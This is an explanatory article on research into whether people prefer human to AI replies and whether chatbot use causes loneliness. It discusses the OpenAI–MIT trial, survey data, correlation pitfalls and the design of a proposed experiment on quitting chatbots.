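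In the first study, participants chose the human deck in about 11 of the 20 situations (57%). Among 196 students in the second study, the share was 58%. Yet people rated the AI's replies higher, by about 0.9 points out of seven in the first study and 0.8 in the second. People also preferred humans in a later study, in which 148 participants wrote about events in their own lives, knowing they would get real replies to two of them.

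People didn't seem to be choosing humans out of respect for their effort. In the first study, they preferred humans on average, even though they thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. Those who saw relatively more effort in the human replies did choose humans more often.

A 57% share is a much weaker preference than in the survey, where 84% of companion users who picked a side preferred friends and family to AI. The humans in the first card experiment, though, were students whom the participants would never meet. Participants probably also split their choices more evenly out of curiosity, since they had 20 turns and would want to try both decks. In the first study, 61% of people mostly chose humans and 25% mostly chose AI.

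Rubin and colleagues offered people a choice between an immediate reply from AI and a delayed reply from a human, and found that people would wait considerably longer for the human. The customer service surveys show the same pattern, though in this study nobody needed the human to give a refund or fix anything. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also concludes that people prefer to hear from a human, even though they rate AI's words as more empathic. They rate those words lower when they know AI wrote them.

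These experiments make it quite believable that people who answered "human interaction" in Future's survey were sincere, even if they kept using chatbots. Many participants who preferred human replies also took several from the AI deck.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

If chatbots made people lonely, giving them up might be a sensible way to reconnect with other people. In the best-known trial, from 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

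Only differences between these groups can show what the chatbot caused, and those differences were modest. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first looked better than text for both loneliness and dependence. That advantage faded among heavy users, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link with heavy use is a correlation.

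People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This result made headlines, but it too was a correlation, because the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to heavy use.

Overall, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't rule out other causes for these changes, such as weather or a season that kept people at home.

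Most studies comparing chatbots with human partners have been short. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues reported in 2025 that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an older experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

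A conversation can make someone feel better without making their life less lonely. A chatbot can match a stranger in an experiment more easily than it can match a friend, because the stranger offers no more prospect of a lasting relationship than the chatbot does. A friend can also visit, introduce you to other people and ask for help in return. One user of an AI companion wrote that giving to others is an important part of real relationships, and that AI gets no self-worth from how anyone feels about it.

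#### Why the link can run either way

Heavy chatbot use and loneliness could be correlated for several reasons. Hours spent with a chatbot may replace hours with friends. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Or a third factor, such as an illness or a move to a new city, may leave a person both isolated and in need of advice.

Some people were clearly isolated before they turned to AI. "I have no friends," one respondent wrote in the American survey, adding that they would probably rather chat to friends if they had any. Another relied on AI for social contact because poor health kept them isolated. A few quotations can't show how common this is, but a simple example shows how much it could distort a correlation.

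Suppose that 20 of 100 adults are lonely, and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness at all. Lonely people are twice as likely to be heavy users, at 20% against 10%. There would then be 4 lonely heavy users and 8 who aren't lonely:

Lonely among heavy users: 4 / 12 ≈ 33%

Lonely among everyone else: 16 / 88 ≈ 18%

Heavy users would be nearly twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. If the chatbot instead helped one of the four lonely heavy users stop feeling lonely, the share among heavy users would fall to 3 in 12, or 25%, which is still higher than 18%. So a chatbot that reduces loneliness could still have lonelier users than average.

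The opposite mistake is also possible. If sociable people were the most enthusiastic users, a chatbot that was slowly isolating them might look harmless for years. Zhao's earlier research with colleagues linked the use of companions on Character.AI to lower well-being. Zhao says that such survey results show only correlations, and cites this as a reason to turn to experiments.

Following the same people over time helps a little, because it shows whether loneliness or heavy use came first. But it can't rule out an outside cause. A divorce, for example, might lead to more chatbot use in the first month and more loneliness in the third.

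### Whether people who cut back see more of each other

None of these studies shows that people who cut their AI use spend more time with others. The trial by OpenAI and MIT gave people a chatbot but didn't test the effect of taking one away. The label experiments measured reactions to single replies, and the surveys didn't compare the same people's social lives before and after they cut back.

The closest thing to direct evidence is users' own opinion. Pew Research Center asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their relationships with other people. Some 13% said they help, 15% said they hurt and 72% said neither. Chance could easily explain the gap between 13% and 15%. Among companion users, only 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people. People may not notice a habit slowly reducing their time with friends, but the 72% who see neither effect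 have no obvious reason to quit for the sake of their relationships.

Some people also seem to be withdrawing from other technology. Ofcom reports that 49% of British social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, though it warns that a change of method makes this trend only indicative. Some people it interviewed now leave their phones behind when they go out. People who have stopped posting may be spending time with friends or still scrolling without posting.

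Most people also spend too little time using chatbots for quitting to change much. Someone who barely met Microsoft's threshold for an AI user would gain only three minutes a day with friends, even if they quit and spent all the saved time with them. Most people would presumably use some of that time to look up on a search engine what they used to ask the chatbot.

People who talk to AI for company for long stretches have the most to gain. In an experiment, researchers could recruit them, pay a random half to stop for a month, and have everyone keep a diary of the time they spend with other people. The researchers would need to be careful with anyone who relies on the chatbot in a crisis, since some companion users wrote that they confide suicidal thoughts to it.

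The number of participants needed depends on how much social time varies between people. Suppose that the standard deviation is 150 minutes a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of *g* minutes, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (150 / *g*)²

people. For a gain of 30 minutes a day, which is possible only for heavy users, that is about 390 people per group. For ten minutes it is about 3,500. For the three minutes that a light user could gain at most, it is about 39,000. Measuring everyone's social time before the experiment as well would reduce these numbers, because each person could then serve partly as their own comparison.
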